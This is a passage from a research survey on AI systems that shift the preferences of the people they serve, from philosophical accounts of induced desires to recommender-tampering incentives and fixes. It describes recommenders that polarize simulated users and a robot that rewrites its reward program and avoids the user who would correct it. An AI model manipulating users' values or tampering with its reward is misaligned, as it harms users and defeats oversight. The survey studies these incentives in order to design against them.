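Some desire theorists accept that replacing a person's desires can benefit them. Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, describes a billionaire who offers you a new life in a city that doesn't appeal to you, with friends you have no wish to meet and a career that bores you. If you accept, you can never go back. The offer includes a "complacency pill" that will gradually make you want all of this and stop missing your old life. Your old life is decent but has some disappointments, and the new one would fulfil far more of the desires you would have while living it.

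Heathwood would refuse, as he thinks nearly everyone would, but he believes the new life would be better for him. He thinks judging both lives by his actual desires has worse implications. Suppose he has no wish to try an unfamiliar cuisine, but would love it if he did. His actual desires favor his usual dull dinner, yet it seems wrong to conclude that the dull dinner is better for him. The standard's verdict would also depend on his choice. If he refuses the billionaire, his actual desires are his old ones and the new life is worse, but if he accepts, his actual desires become the new ones and the new life is better.

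Heathwood does not think refusing would be irrational, because a person may have reasons to do something other than what is best for them. So Alice may have a complaint even if her assistant made her better off. But he leaves open what would make the refusal rational, so he does not say what her complaint would be.

#### Restricting which desires count

One common fix is to count only the desires people would have if they were fully informed. In an earlier paper, *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, Heathwood objects that a fully informed person could still change their mind about what they want for its own sake, so their informed desires might conflict over time just as their ordinary ones do.

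Forrester considers a rule that people should change their desires only in ways that make them more coherent, which would forbid the desire machine's sudden overhaul. But his own adult desires are hardly a more coherent version of those he had at five, and there was nothing wrong with that change. The rule also concerns only whether to enter the machine, and does not imply that life afterward is any worse.

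Forrester prefers to treat desire like fear. Fear is fitting if its object is dangerous, and a desire is fitting if its object is worth wanting. The more fitting a desire is, the more its fulfillment adds to a person's life. Someone who comes out of the machine wanting every injustice in the world therefore gains little when injustices occur. This account handles the machine case correctly, and it can allow for differences between people, because what is worth wanting may depend on who they are. But, as Forrester admits, it relies on a standard beyond what people actually want. A developer who used it would have to decide whether contentment with fast food is fitting for Alice, the same judgment that privileged reward requires.

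### Parfit's addictive drug

Ten years after Nozick's machine appeared, Parfit tested desire theories on an induced desire. In his thought experiment, he offers to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. Every morning afterwards, you will wake with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire becomes unpleasant only if it goes unfulfilled for an hour, and he will give you ample supplies, so that will never happen. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful, and the rest of your life goes on as before.

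*Summative* theories add up a person's fulfilled desires and subtract the unfulfilled ones, giving stronger desires more weight. With made-up numbers, suppose each day's injection counts for 10 and your regret that day about being an addict counts for −2. The drug then adds 8 points a day, or 2,920 a year, so on these theories Parfit has made your life better by addicting you. He finds this implausible, since the injections do nothing except satisfy a craving that he created. Real-time reward has the same weakness because it also adds up satisfaction moment by moment.

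Fixing the theory by ignoring any desire that the person would rather not have would create another problem. People in severe pain strongly want it to stop, and they would rather not have that desire. If it didn't count, the theory would imply that the pain could not be bad for them.

Parfit's solution is to count only *global* preferences, which concern a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer not to become an addict, and once addicted you would prefer to be cured. You took the morning cravings into account when you formed those preferences, so Parfit does not count them again. He uses the same distinction to compare fifty superb years with an endless life that is barely worth living. The mildly pleasant days of the endless life would eventually add up to more than the fifty years, but he would still prefer the fifty years.

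Heathwood doubts that the drug case is possible. A person who badly wants an injection, knows they are getting it and still wants it while it happens would surely enjoy it. This follows from Parfit's own definition of a pleasant experience as one that a person wants while having it. If the injections are pleasant and harmless, the case resembles a friend introducing you to coffee. Heathwood suspects that the word "addictive" makes readers assume that something about the injections must be bad. He also finds the definition of a global preference unclear, since a person can consider a single morning's injection as a whole.

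These objections weaken the drug case as a refutation of summative theories. Global theories have a different problem, which matters more for an AI that can change people thoroughly. They support Parfit's conclusion only because the addict still regrets the addiction. If the drug also removed the regret and made the addict glad to be addicted, the addict's global preferences would favor the drug too.

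### Preferences that adjust to what is available

People also come to accept their circumstances without any machine or drug. Philosophers call a preference *adaptive* if it has adjusted to what a person can get. The classic discussion is Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), which takes its title from the fable of the fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster criticized the utilitarian practice of judging social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. If the fox no longer wants the grapes, a utilitarian has no reason to regret that it cannot have them, and by the same logic a society could solve poverty by getting poor people to expect less.

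Elster objected to only some of these adjustments. A Stoic who deliberately trains himself to want less is shaping his own character, whereas the fox's desires change without its knowledge. Elster also separated adaptation from learning by asking what would happen if the lost option came back. Someone who has tried both city and country life and settled on the country will not change their mind just because a flat in the city becomes available, but an adaptive preference tends to reverse when the option returns.

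Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to women in India in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Vasanti had stayed for years with a husband who beat her, and had regarded this as painful but part of a woman's lot. Jayamma carried bricks for less money than men earned and did not complain. Nussbaum argues that governments should not take such acceptance as evidence that all is well. She thinks they should secure certain capabilities for everyone, including bodily safety and control over one's surroundings, even if some people have learned not to demand them.

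Donald Bruckner's "In Defense of Adaptive Preferences" (2009) argues that a preference is not irrational just because it has adapted. People constantly adjust their aims to what is feasible, and someone who keeps longing for an impossible career may be worse off than someone who comes to love an available one. In Bruckner's view, an adaptive preference can be rational and worth acting on if the person would endorse it on reflection. Outsiders therefore should not assume that anyone content with little is deluded. Elizabeth Barnes has raised a related complaint that when disabled people say their lives go well, others often dismiss this as mere adaptation.

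Reflective endorsement works as a test only if whatever changed the preference did not also change how the person reflects. That condition plausibly holds for many ordinary adjustments. It is less plausible for Vasanti, whose upbringing shaped both what she tolerated and what she thought a wife could reasonably expect, and for anyone who talks every day to an assistant that benefits from their approval.

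Alice's new taste is also not an adaptive preference in Elster's sense. Good food was available to her all along, so his test would not detect the change, because there is no lost option to restore. A feed could, however, produce an adaptive preference by showing a user only a narrow range of things until they stopped wanting anything else. Restoring the full range might then show whether their taste had adapted.

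### Being glad whichever way it goes

Some choices change people so much that they would endorse whatever they had chosen. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls these *transformative* in *Transformative Experience* (2014) and gives the example of being offered the chance to become a vampire. All your friends have accepted. They say they love their new lives, but that no human could understand what it is like. Their enthusiasm is hard to use as evidence, because the change itself may have made them like being vampires.

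Parfit gives a milder case in which he can either stay at home and read *King Lear* or go to a party. He stays at home and never regrets it, but he would never have regretted the party either. If a lack of regret proved that he had chosen the better evening, each evening would be better than the other, which is a contradiction. He concludes that we must compare how he would have felt in each case. If he would be very glad to have read the play and only mildly glad to have gone to the party, the play gives him the better evening.

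The comparison works for Parfit's choice of evening because nobody is manipulating how glad he will be. Heathwood's billionaire can make the comparison favor the new life by using a stronger pill. Similarly, a system that learns from ratings can strengthen the user's enthusiasm for one option, and it never receives the rating the user would have given the other.

Paul and Sunstein discuss the same difficulty for their test of nudges, which relies on people's own later judgment. If a government could nudge people toward having children or toward staying childless, and most would be glad afterward either way, both nudges would pass the test. The test would then give the government no reason to choose one over the other. The government would have to either leave the choice to the people concerned or rely on an independent view of what is good for them.

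### Judging a change by how it came about

If satisfaction afterward cannot show that a change in desires was acceptable, perhaps the history of the change can. John Christman developed an account of this kind in the early 1990s. On his account, a desire is a person's own only if they did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted had they paid attention to it. The lack of resistance must also not be due to anything that impairs self-reflection. The complacency pill fails this test if it works by dulling a person's ability to question their new desires, however happy they are with the result.

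The AI safety researcher Nora Ammann has applied a similar idea to AI. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* argues from three premises: human values are malleable, some but not all changes to them are problematic, and AI systems are increasingly able to affect how people's values change. Ammann calls the acceptable changes *legitimate*, a term borrowed from political philosophy, where it usually concerns the procedures of institutions rather than the quality of their decisions. Whether a change is legitimate depends largely on self-determination, or how far the person could direct the process.

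*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann's workshop paper, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value changes nor prevent legitimate ones. An assistant would violate the first requirement if it talked Alice out of caring about her health. Holding her to her original instruction after she had thought carefully and changed her mind would violate the second. Carroll and colleagues call this second harm reward lock-in.

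We can distinguish Bob's conversion from Diana's new energy by looking at the process behind each change, provided Diana agreed to the nudges. The process also gives Alice grounds for complaint, even if Heathwood were right that her new life is better for her. She had asked for one thing, and the assistant changed her without giving her a chance to object.

Self-determination is hard to define, though. Suppose Pettigrew's Fernando binds himself to giving part of his pension to charity, and later sincerely wants to be released. Self-determination supports both holding him to his earlier choice and respecting his current one by releasing him. Children also pose a difficulty, because they have little control over how they acquire their first values, but nobody thinks every upbringing is illegitimate.

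Whether preferences change through a good process also does not determine whether the outcome is good. Someone might reason their way freely into a cult, while someone else might escape one because a friend lied to them. The lie may still be illegitimate, but that does not determine whether the friend should have told it. Nozick's concern about the kind of life people end up with therefore remains even if every change in their preferences was legitimate.

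The hardest cases for AI may be those in which each step looks fine. For example, an assistant could always tell the truth, answer every question and stop whenever the user asks. It could have access to a hundred true and relevant facts about diet, and have learned which ten would leave this user content to eat badly and which ten would persuade her to eat well. Either selection could change her mind through only true information and her own reasoning. She would have directed the process in the sense that she weighed each fact freely, but the assistant would have determined her conclusion.

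## Designing objectives that give no reason to change the person

Nobody could check every true fact an assistant chooses to mention or every post a feed puts near the top, so some researchers have looked for objectives under which a system gains nothing by changing the person it serves. Such a system might still change people as a side effect.

### Tracing an incentive through a diagram

Whether a system can raise its score by changing someone depends on whether its choices can affect that person and whether the change can affect its score. A causal influence diagram shows these relationships with nodes and arrows. A decision node stands for the system's choice, a utility node for the quantity it tries to maximize, and chance nodes for the other relevant variables, such as the user's opinions. An arrow into a decision node shows what information the system has when it chooses. Any other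 arrow means that the first node can affect the second.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives such a diagram for a recommender that chooses posts to get clicks. The recommender uses a model of the user's original opinions. The posts affect the user's later opinions, and the clicks depend on both the posts and those opinions.

The paper then defines an *instrumental control incentive*. Suppose the recommender could show a user one set of posts but give them the opinions they would have had after seeing a different set. The recommender has a control incentive on the user's opinions if this power would change its expected number of clicks. The paper proves that a control incentive on a variable is possible only if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that variable, to the utility. Such a path runs through the user's later opinions but not their original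 ones, because nothing the recommender does now can change what the user used to think.

A designer can apply the rule using only the arrows, without knowing how strongly posts affect opinions. A missing path therefore proves that there is no control incentive, but a path proves only that one is possible. The posts might hardly affect anyone's opinions, or might affect them in ways that make no difference to clicks. The diagram also doesn't show which of two incentives is stronger, and it can mislead a designer who leaves out an arrow.

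A designer can remove a control incentive over a user's opinions by breaking the causal path from the system's actions through those opinions to its reward. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts rather than the clicks it actually gets. If that model describes the user's original preferences, later opinions no longer affect the reward. The model's predictions must not reflect the effects of earlier posts, so they suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it alone. Shortening the horizon also breaks paths, and *MONA* (2025) uses the same rule to prove that its short-horizon training method leaves no control incentive over later states.

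### When a recommender can learn to tamper with its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, argue that a recommender's records leave out the user's interests. In their example, two students click on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest in politics and the other because friends appear in the photographs. Their records are identical, but the first student is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The paper's causal diagram therefore includes the user's hidden interests as a separate chance node. Recommendations affect these interests, the interests affect what the user clicks on next, and the clicks determine the reward.

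They give two definitions of user tampering:

- It is *learnable* if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user's hidden interests. This means that it can affect them and that doing so would raise its expected reward.
- A recommender *exploits* it if, in at least one situation, its learned policy makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned in a world where recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences.

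A recommender that could learn to tamper with users' preferences won't necessarily do so, just as Krueger and colleagues' learning algorithms don't always pursue an incentive that is present.

The definition of exploitation suits simulations, where a researcher can switch off the effect on preferences, retrain the recommender and compare the results, but a company cannot switch off that effect in real users. The definition also covers more than the word "tampering" suggests. Holding back a dull cooking video because it might put the user off cooking would count as exploitation, since the feed would have shown the video if the video could not affect the user's interest in cooking.

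### Why fixes for reward tampering do not simply carry over

A system can also raise its score by interfering with the process that calculates it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies this with a robot that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its user wants diamonds in the goal area, but the robot's reward program mistakenly rewards rocks and penalizes diamonds. If the robot passes the user, the user corrects the program. The robot can also change the program by stepping on certain squares.

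The paper compares several designs, which differ in the reward function that the robot uses to evaluate its plans:

| Design | Reward function used to evaluate plans | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | Whatever the program will be at each moment | Makes the program reward both objects, then collects both |
| Current reward, planning for changes | The present program, knowing that a later one may control its actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
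| Current reward, ignoring changes | The present program, as if it would always control its actions | Does not avoid the user, who corrects the program, and collects diamonds |
| Direct learning | What the user really wants, with the correction as evidence | Goes to the user, then collects diamonds |
| Counterfactual reward | The program that would have resulted if the robot had followed a safe policy | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds |

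The paper mentions social media as a possible real case. If algorithms influence users' emotions to get more likes, as Russell suggested, they are already tampering with their reward process. Kasirzadeh and Evans disagree, because a recommender's reward function is a fixed rule, such as one point per click, that stays the same when a user becomes a partisan. The user is part of the environment, and the recommender has changed how that environment will respond to its next recommendation. They call this "transition tampering".

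The difference matters because the fixes rely on assumptions that hold for the robot but not for a feed. The robot's user wants diamonds whatever the robot does, whereas a reader's interests depend partly on the feed. Several of the fixes also assume that the hidden preferences do not affect how the rest of the world develops. This is reasonable on the grid, where wanting diamonds does not move them. But a reader's interests produce the clicks that make up the recommender's record of the world, and the recommender needs those clicks to learn which recommendations work. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore rule out direct learning, counterfactual reward, and the design that plans for changes to its reward.

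They think the design that ignores changes could be adapted into the fix from *Agent Incentives*, but object that the model of the user's preferences would go out of date. *HorizonBench* (2026), which tests whether AI models track users' changing preferences over many conversations, describes the same error. A model that relies on an outdated preference ranks replies "by a reward the user no longer holds". The changes in that test come from events in the user's life, so the model should clearly follow them. A real system would also have to recognize changes it had caused itself.

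Kasirzadeh and Evans give good reasons not to copy these fixes unchanged. Their argument is weaker against counterfactual methods in general, because an earlier version lets people's preferences affect the rest of the world.

### Scoring a system as if it had not changed the person

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to harm it by deliberate action. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Farquhar and colleagues would rather remove the system's incentive to control those beliefs than have designers write down which beliefs are desirable and reward them.

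A path-specific objective counts all the effects of an action on the score except those that pass through the delicate part of the world. To calculate it, designers choose a default action and work out how the person's preferences would develop under it. They then score each possible action as if the preferences had developed in that way:

ordinary score of action *a* = U(*a*, Z<sub>*a*</sub>)

path-specific score of action *a* = U(*a*, Z<sub>*ā*</sub>)

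Here Z<sub>*a*</sub> stands for the preferences the person would have after action *a*, and Z<sub>*ā*</sub> for those they would have after the default action *ā*.

#### A worked example

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a feed must pick one topic and show ten videos about it each week for two weeks. The user would click on six out of ten cooking videos and four out of ten political ones. After a week of political videos, the user would click on nine out of ten of them. The default is to show cooking, which leaves the user's interests unchanged.

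| Topic | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| Politics | 4 + 9 = 13 | 4 + 4 = 8 |

The ordinary objective favors politics because of the extra clicks in the second week. The path-specific objective favors cooking because it leaves out those clicks, which the user would make only after the feed had changed their interests.

The feed can still respond to changes it did not cause. If an election had already raised the user's interest in politics to nine, the calculation would start from there and politics would score higher. This is an advantage over a preference model that designers build once and never update.

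But the result depends on the default. If the default feed were full of politics, the user's interest in politics would rise to nine there too. Politics would then have a path-specific score of 4 + 9 = 13, higher than cooking's. Farquhar and colleagues recommend simulating what would happen under a policy that the designers trust. If that is impossible, designers can assume a rule for how preferences usually develop, or hold them at their present values.

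Simulating a trusted policy is similar to Carroll and colleagues' natural-shift reward. Both would keep Derek writing poetry after he came to hate it.

#### Taking advantage of an accident

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path beside a river. The long way is worth 1 point, and the short way is worth 10 if it is clear. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. If the designers treat the person's position as delicate and score the agent as if the person stayed on the path, the agent takes the long way.

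But if the agent knocks the person into the river by accident, it takes the short way. The paper defends this as the flexibility that people often want from an agent. That flexibility is less attractive when the accident changes someone's preferences. If a feed turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist by mistake, an agent with the same objective would take his new preferences as its starting point and show him more conspiracy theories.

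#### What happened in a simulated feed

The paper also tests the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated recommender, which has ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who click become more active, and everyone becomes more interested in the kinds of article they see. At regular intervals, copies of the most successful recommenders replace the least successful. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences, but not their loyalty, as delicate, because they saw nothing wrong with a feed that builds loyalty through good service.

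All three ways of estimating how preferences would have developed reduced the drift in users' preferences by a similar amount, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15 percent more training time. Simulating a default policy worked slightly better than the other two.

The drift continued, though. Even a recommender that chose articles at random changed people's preferences, because these users became more interested in whatever they saw. Accurate recommenders caused faster drift because they showed the same topics more often. For the same reason, Krueger and colleagues' own remedy, which moves recommenders between separate groups of users, reduced drift only at first, by slowing learning. It eventually made the recommendations more accurate, and the users' preferences drifted further.

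#### Harm without an incentive

The same thing can happen in the worked example. Suppose the user initially clicks on seven out of ten political videos and six out of ten cooking videos, and that political videos gradually make them more extreme. The path-specific objective scores politics at 14 and cooking at 12, so the feed shows political videos and makes the user more extreme, even though that change adds nothing to its score.

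Farquhar and colleagues call a delicate part of the world *stable* if side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. Their method is safe only if the delicate part is stable, and they point out that earlier proposals of the same kind depend on this too. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people encounter many different influences and can think for themselves. But they admit that the content a user finds most interesting could also be what would radicalize them. Nobody knows how to prove that something is stable, though a single example can show that it isn't. This seems a more serious problem for a feed than the choice of default, because the videos that hold someone's attention are plausibly the ones most likely to change them.

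Path-specific effects are also hard to estimate. For the feed, a company would need to know how a user would click after a week of political videos if the videos had left their interests unchanged. An A/B test can't measure this, because anyone who sees the videos also undergoes whatever change they cause. Experiments alone can't identify path-specific effects, except those that take only a single step. Researchers can calculate the effects in a simulation, where they control how people change, but for real users they have to add assumptions. They also have to measure psychological states such as beliefs, draw the right causal diagram, and make a moral decision about what counts as delicate.

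### Learning a reward that the learner cannot push around

Armstrong and colleagues address the problem by studying how an agent learns its reward function. They describe a learning process as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible reward function, given everything the agent has done and observed. The process is *unriggable* if the agent's choice of policy cannot change the expected reward function, which is the average of the possible functions weighted by their probabilities. It is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment.

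Their example of the child who asks a parent for career advice can be either, both or neither, depending on what the parents would say:

| What the parents would say | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Both "banker" or both "doctor", with equal chances | None, because either parent reveals the same answer | Uninfluenceable, and so unriggable |
| Each parent equally likely to say either, independently | Changes the answer if they disagree, but not the average | Unriggable but influenceable |
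| Mother certain to say "banker", father certain to say "doctor" | Decides the answer | Riggable |

When the parents' answers are independent, the child cannot steer the average toward banking, but can still avoid the answer that matters. In the grid version, the father stands closer than the mother, so the agent learns to ask him to save moves, and it expects to score 5.2. But the researchers had set the mother's answer as the correct one. Judged by her answers, the agent averages 2.45, whereas asking her would have earned it 5.0.

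An agent with a riggable learning process can even accept a guaranteed loss, as the child does by giving up a point to ask the mother and ending up worse off by both the banker's and the doctor's standards. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never accepts such a loss. They also prove that, for any riggable process, some relabeling of the reward functions would lead the agent to accept one.

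They show that designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by using a counterfactual. In the earlier example, the agent must maximize whatever reward function is in an envelope an hour from now, and it can write that function itself. If its instructions refer instead to what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, the agent can still put in its own message, but that message gives it no evidence about what would otherwise have been there.

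#### What "uninfluenceable" can mean when preferences move

In the child's case, the parents' answers exist before anyone asks, but Alice's June preferences do not yet exist in January and depend partly on the assistant. Suppose she has a 70 percent chance of still wanting to diet in June if she never uses the assistant, but only a 20 percent chance if it spends the spring soothing her worries. If the assistant will be scored by her actual preferences in June, soothing her changes the weights on the two possible reward functions from 70 and 30 percent to 20 and 80 percent. The process is therefore riggable, even if the assistant reads her preferences perfectly.

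Designers can restore uninfluenceability by basing the objective on something the assistant cannot affect. They could use Alice's preferences in January, which gives Carroll and colleagues' initial reward, or the preferences she would have had in June without the assistant, which gives the natural-shift reward. Both objectives meet Armstrong and colleagues' definition, but they are still open to objections. One objection is that they can hold Alice to preferences she has good reason to abandon.

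Uninfluenceability constrains how a system learns its standard, but a designer still has to choose the standard. Suppose the assistant is scored using a fact about Alice that stays the same while her preferences change. This could be how she would respond to each possible way of treating her. Perhaps she would come to accept fast food if the assistant soothed her, and come to love cooking if it encouraged her. The assistant could learn this fact without altering it, but the fact does not determine which of these possible future Alices should do the scoring.

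The counterfactual also becomes harder to estimate the longer Alice uses the assistant. After six months of daily conversation, her ratings show what she wants now but are weaker evidence of what she would have wanted without it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the default policy. For example, the assistant could disregard a sensible change in Alice's goals if she made it after reading a good nutrition book the assistant recommended.

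Uninfluenceable learning does not rule out unpleasant methods either. An agent that cannot influence what it learns about the user's preferences may still have a reason to learn it quickly, and the same paper mentions forcefully interrogating the user as one possibility.

### Assistance games

Russell and others have proposed building AI systems that are uncertain about what people want. In an *assistance game*, a person and an AI assistant act in the same world and share a reward function that only the person knows. *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses a standard version in which the reward function is drawn at random once, at the start. The assistant knows how likely each reward function was but not which one was drawn, so it has to learn from what the person does.

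Uncertainty about what a person wants gives the assistant a reason to ask questions and accept corrections. Suppose Alice wants either soup or salad, and the assistant thinks them equally likely. The right meal scores 10 points, the wrong one scores 0, and asking her first subtracts 1 point. Guessing would score 5 on average, while asking would score 9. If she stops the assistant halfway through making soup, that is evidence that she wanted salad, so the assistant has no reason to resist.

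It also has no reason to talk her into liking soup, because the score depends on the reward function drawn at random at the start, and talking to her cannot change that. This is the direct-learning design in the rocks-and-diamonds example. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, such an agent has no reason to influence what the user tells it except to make the information more revealing.

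The protection depends on how accurately the assistant models the link between Alice's behavior and what she wants. The designer has to supply that model, because the assistant never observes the true reward and so cannot check the model against it. Designers often assume that people act roughly rationally on their preferences. An assistant with this model might cheer Alice up without meaning to change her diet, see her order fast food, and conclude that she had wanted fast food from the start.

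Early work on assistance games used small problems, with about ten possible reward functions or fewer and goals such as collecting lemons. *AssistanceZero* scales the method to about 10<sup>400</sup> possibilities, but the uncertainty is still about one unchanging goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) likewise assumes an objective that the human knows and the robot must discover.

#### When the reward function is not fixed

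The obvious extension lets the person's reward function change from step to step and has the assistant maximize the total. That total is real-time reward, so the incentive that Carroll and colleagues found in Bob's case returns if the assistant's actions can influence those changes. Uncertainty about what Bob wants makes the assistant cautious only until it learns how to change him.

A more modest extension keeps the reward function fixed but lets the person discover it gradually. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) imagine a film recommender whose user tries many genres before finding that thrillers are their favorite. They assume that the user's average loss from choosing badly shrinks toward zero over time. An observer can then do almost as well as the user just by predicting that the user will like whatever they chose last.

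But the observer may never learn how strong the user's preferences are. Someone who slightly prefers thrillers to comedies and someone who can hardly bear comedies may both end up watching only thrillers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee recovering the strength of preferences from such a learner. They get better results by assuming that people keep making some mistakes, and fewer when more is at stake. The observer can then infer how much worse the user finds comedies from how often they still pick one.

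This model covers what Russell calls preference update, but not preference change. If the assistant had soothed Alice until she was content with fast food, an observer using this model would conclude that she had discovered what she liked.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) allows the person's preferences to change. In each round, the person learns what they currently want and acts, and the assistant sees only the action and then responds. The paper gives efficient learning methods for both. Using them, the two together earn, on average in the long run, at least about 63 percent of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. Under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient method can guarantee a higher percentage. The guarantee holds only if the whole sequence of preferences is settled before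 the first round, so preferences may change in any way as long as nothing the assistant does affects them.

Without that condition, the guarantee fails. In the proof, an adversary sees everything that has happened so far and then chooses what the person will want next. Suppose the person might want any of three dishes but has only two buttons for telling the assistant which. A fixed code chosen in hindsight could leave out the dish that came up least often and use one button for each of the others, so it would have been right in at least two thirds of the rounds. The adversary can limit any pair of learners to being right in half.

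It can do this because the two learners choose their strategies separately in each round. The assistant can serve a dish correctly more than half the time only if it interprets some button as that dish more than half the time. If two dishes each have such a button, no button is left for the third, and the assistant serves that dish correctly at most half the time. The adversary makes the person want that dish, so the learners fall short of the best fixed code by at least a sixth of all rounds, however long they play.

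This result shows that no guarantee can cover every way in which preferences might respond to what an assistant does. It does not show that assistants must fail with ordinary users, since real people do not change their tastes to defeat their assistants. The measure of success also takes the person's preferences as given and compares the assistant only with what other strategies would have earned from those same preferences, so an assistant that got someone to want the same easy dish every night could score very well.

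## Simulated recommender systems that learn to shift their users

The arguments so far show that a system can gain by changing people, but a system might never learn how during training. Researchers first studied this with simulated users. In a simulation, they can see what every user wants at every moment, which no company can do with real people. But the researchers have to write the rules by which users change, and the results depend heavily on those rules.

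### A worse guess that pays off later

Krueger and colleagues introduced the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change in an algorithm's data that the algorithm itself causes. A news feed that changes its readers causes this kind of shift. Snow also shifts the data of a program that learned to predict car crashes in summer, but that shift is not auto-induced, because the program did not cause the snow.

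A feed can make its readers' clicks easier to predict by changing who its readers are or by changing what they like. Suppose it predicts the clicks of half its readers with 90 percent accuracy and those of the other half with 50 percent, for an overall accuracy of 70 percent. If the second half leave because the stories annoy them, accuracy rises to 90 percent, although nobody's interests have changed. It would rise just as much if they stayed and became as predictable as the first half. The company could not tell from the accuracy figure alone which of these had happened, or whether the feed had become better at predicting clicks.

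Krueger and colleagues built two simple tests to find out which training methods pick up on such opportunities. In one, a program repeatedly guesses two random numbers that average zero, and its penalty is the square of each error. Zero is the best guess for both. But if the program guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round.

If both numbers have a variance of 1, guessing zero gives an average penalty of 1 for each. Guessing just over 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to the penalty in every round, but from the second round on it removes the whole penalty for the first number.

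| Round | Average penalty, guessing zero for both | Average penalty, guessing just over 0.5 for the second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Total | 6 | 4.75 |

Making the worse guess loses a little accuracy now but makes later guesses easier. A program that only improves its current guess should not do this, and with ordinary training the rate of worse guesses settled near zero, as intended.

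Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, the outer process described earlier. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth of the programs with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Some copies happened to guess high, which made the number in the next round easier to predict. They then looked better than the rest, so the outer process copied them. With large populations, the programs often learned to make the worse guess, even though the penalty was the same as before. Shorter intervals between replacements made this more likely.

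#### When a one-step horizon is not enough

The other test is a game that an agent plays against its past self. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next, so an agent that counts only its immediate reward should never cooperate. Ordinary training again produced the intended behavior, but agents trained with population-based training often cooperated.

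This happened even when the outer process replaced copies after every round, so its time horizon was no longer than the agents'. Krueger and colleagues think the selection process rewards habitual cooperation because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round, and is now collecting the point it earned then.

They found the same mistake in Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action brings. They set it to count only immediate reward, yet in 10 of 30 runs it learned to cooperate most of the time. The agent tended to repeat its last action, so it mostly experienced cooperating right after it had cooperated, when the reward is 0, and defecting right after it had defected, when the reward is −0.5. This made cooperation look better than it was. The agents had a contrived starting point, and without it they always learned to defect, so this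 may be rare in practice. Still, setting a system to count only immediate reward does not guarantee that it will act as if only immediate reward matters.

#### Moving the learners around

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*. Several learners train in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and repeatedly swap copies. A learner that makes an immediate sacrifice moves to another copy before it can benefit, and the learner that replaces it benefits instead. This removes the advantage that would lead the outer process to favor the learner that made the sacrifice.

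In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level seen with ordinary training. In the worst exception, a population of ten with replacement after every round, agents still cooperated up to a fifth of the time.

The remedy failed in the simulated news feed that Farquhar and colleagues later reused. Krueger and colleagues think it does not suit that setting because each copy of the audience develops differently, so the best recommendations for one may be wrong for another. A real platform would have the same problem, since its groups of users are never identical.

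Population-based training made the simulated feed more accurate and improved its accuracy faster. It also made the audience and its interests change faster, and made those interests change more overall. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up almost the whole audience.

Accurate feeds change these simulated users faster in any case, so faster drift alone does not show that a feed was exploiting an incentive. Comparing equally accurate feeds gives better evidence. Above 60 percent accuracy, feeds with population-based training shifted their users more than the others did, and at low accuracy they shifted them less. This pattern appeared only when the audience started out evenly mixed and users' loyalty changed faster than their interests.

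### An agent that polarizes users before serving them

Kasirzadeh and Evans objected that platforms don't use population-based training of small networks to build recommenders that plan ahead. They used Q-learning with a long horizon instead. Their agent recommended 30 political articles to each user, one at a time, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source for each. It earned one point per click. It could see how many articles from each source it had shown and how many the user had clicked on, but not the user's opinions.

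The simulation had five users. The strong left-winger started with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance for anything else. The moderate left-winger's chances were 30 percent for left-wing articles, 25 percent for centrist ones and 10 percent for right-wing ones. Two right-wing users mirrored these, and a centrist had a 40 percent chance of clicking on centrist articles and 20 percent for either side.

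Kasirzadeh and Evans then added a rule for how users change. Whenever a left-wing or right-wing user sees an article from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on articles from their own side rises on average, up to a maximum of 75 percent. They based this on research by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization.

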